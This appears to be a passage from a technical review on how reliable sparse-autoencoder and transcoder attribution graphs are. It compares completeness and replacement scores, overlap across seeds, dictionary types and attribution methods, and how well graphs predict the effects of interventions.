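Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from cross-layer transcoders, ordinary per-layer transcoders and neurons on 260 prompts. They scale the absolute edge weights so that each node's inputs sum to 1, then add up the strength of every path, direct or indirect:

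$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

From this they calculate two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit based on how much of the important nodes' input comes from non-error nodes.

Completeness and replacement scores both improved as dictionaries grew, with diminishing returns, and the switch from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped most. On one example prompt, the cross-layer graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the per-layer graph. The gap in replacement scores may come largely from path length. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and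 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

The size comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the larger dictionaries were also trained for longer and, for Haiku, with a stronger sparsity penalty. More importantly, neither score measures whether two graphs give the same explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues compared some explanations by eye. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven latents that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph collapses them into latents at layer 1, which makes it easier to read but hides a loop in the per-layer graph, where latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen one another from layer to layer. If the loop exists in the model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model reaches "Denmark", even though its replacement score may be higher.

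In the report on Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues counted how many latents a graph needs to reach a given share of total influence. They plotted the result for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N". Cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents than single-layer ones. Adding a skip connection, a learned linear map from an MLP's input to its output, reduced the number for both types. The count measures compactness rather than overlap, since two graphs could each need 50 latents without sharing any.

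Even rankings of dictionary types can depend on the particular dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on sparsity and fidelity in GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, but did worse at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares replacement scores on 30 prompts at L0s of 10 to 100. Graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than graphs built from a model's own neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders did not.

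### Rebuilding a graph with another seed

Very few studies rebuild the circuit for the same prompt using a dictionary with a different width, L0 or seed and report how much the two circuits overlap. The compute required may be one reason. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B about 3,800 hours.

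The most direct evidence comes from Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, who trained pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia 70M with six seeds. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and $k$ = 32. Li calculated the edges between the two layers with one seed, then tried to reconstruct them from the edges found with another. The score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert A_t - \hat{A}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert A_t \rVert^2}$$

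where $A_t$ holds the original edge weights at token $t$ and $\hat{A}_t$ the reconstructed ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and a graph with no edges scores 0.

| Edges to reconstruct | What the reconstruction can use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | At most one matching latent for each original latent | 0.22 |
| All | Combinations of a few latents | 0.57 |
| Only those between active latents | Combinations of any latents | 0.85 |
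| Only those between active latents | Combinations of latents active in the second run | 0.47 |

Only 20% of the decoder directions in one run correspond to a single direction in the other, so combinations work much better than one-to-one matches. A researcher who checked whether the same latents reappeared would greatly underestimate how much the two runs agree.

The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 matters in practice because published graphs normally show only active latents. A latent just below the TopK cut-off is left out, though its score may be almost the same as that of a latent just above. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the drop in Li's test, while restoring a random 10% recovered only 11%. Two runs can therefore find similar connections but produce graphs that look different.

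These scores cover every connection between two neighbouring layers on ordinary text, not a pruned circuit for one behaviour, and they weight strong edges heavily. Every run had the same width and $k$, so the scores don't show how much a graph would change with another width or L0.

#### What counts as low overlap

Any overlap figure needs a baseline, because node lists also change with the pruning setting, even when the dictionary stays the same. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the graph has 236 nodes at the loosest setting, 55 at the default and 27 at the strictest. Their method keeps the most influential nodes first, so the largest graph should contain the smallest. If so, the Jaccard index of those two graphs (shared nodes divided by all distinct nodes in the two) would be only 0.11, although they share a prompt and a dictionary.

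The circuit found also depends on the attribution method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two attribution methods to extract circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A low overlap between circuits from two dictionaries, such as 0.2, could therefore be no worse than the overlap after changing only the attribution method.

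The method of comparing circuits can also inflate agreement. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found high overlap between the top ten attention heads in circuits from two models. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random instead of by a fixed rule.

Gemma Scope 2 includes public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 270M and 1B with two widths and two L0s, and extra seeds for one of these settings. For a better test, researchers could build graphs for the same prompts with each transcoder and compare them. But McDougall and colleagues initialized the cross-layer transcoders from trained single-layer ones, so some agreement between the graphs could come from shared starting weights.

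### Four parts of a circuit claim

A circuit claim covers which latents are involved, how they are connected, how much of the behaviour they explain, and what an intervention will do. It can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

In this invented example, a model reads "The nurses near the car" and prefers "are" to "is" by 4.0 units of log-probability. Two dictionaries give these graphs:

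| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents for the noun | "plural noun" | "several people" and "word ending in -s" |
| Latent they activate | "plural verb next" | "'are' next" |
| Contribution along this path | 3.0 | 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0 |
| Contribution of an "end of phrase" latent | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Contribution of errors | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Share explained by latents | 80% | 90% |
| Predicted preference with the noun latents off | 1.0 | 1.0 |

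The two graphs share only one of six latents, "end of phrase", and one of six edges, which runs from that latent to the output. They explain different fractions of the behaviour, but both predict that removing the noun's plural information will lower the preference from 4.0 to 1.0.

The two graphs agree only because the intervention removes the same information from both. Graph B predicts a preference of 2.2 if the "several people" latent alone is switched off, and graph A has no equivalent latent. The shared prediction could also be wrong. If another part of the model compensated and the preference fell only to 2.5, both graphs' predictions would be 1.5 too low.

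#### Edges depend on the type of SAE

An edge is supposed to predict how a later latent will respond when an earlier one changes. Li tested this by switching off one latent at a time and comparing the predicted changes at the next layer with the actual changes. An error of 0 is perfect, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. On the same two layers of a Pythia 70M variant, the median error was 0.075 for ReLU SAEs and 0.794 for TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents.

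Switching off one latent in a TopK SAE often changes which latents make the top k at the next layer, and the usual graph ignores this. When Li recalculated which latents would be active, the TopK error fell to 0.128. The TopK SAEs had reconstructed both layers better than the ReLU ones, so a developer who chose by reconstruction would have picked the dictionary whose usual graph predicts the effects of interventions less accurately. The problem is much smaller when the intervention is weaker. When Li reduced a latent by only 10%, the TopK error was 0.018.

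#### Intervention results need their own test

Better predictions about latents don't guarantee better predictions about the output. Li put the predicted latent values back into Pythia 70M and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form. Over 4,893 interventions, the average prediction error was 0.146 with the usual graph and 0.285 with the corrected one, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. The test held the SAE's reconstruction error fixed, but that error also changes when latents enter or leave the active set, which cancels part of their effect.

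The share explained can also rise while intervention predictions get worse. As Ameisen and colleagues' dictionaries grew, completeness and replacement scores rose, but there were signs that the replacement model matched the original slightly less well after both were altered. At every size, the match was reasonable one layer after the change and worsened over later layers.

A successful intervention can be weaker evidence for a graph than it appears. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention held fixed, their method is almost guaranteed to confirm a direct link from one latent to the next. Effects further along the path are a more informative test of the graph. The team usually changed whole supernodes, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push latents to negative values to change the output.

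An intervention can still be useful when the graph is incomplete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 latents, inspected them, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Another dictionary would probably give a different list of latents to remove. The result would survive if a person could again identify the gender-related latents in that list, but Marks and colleagues report it for only one set of SAEs.
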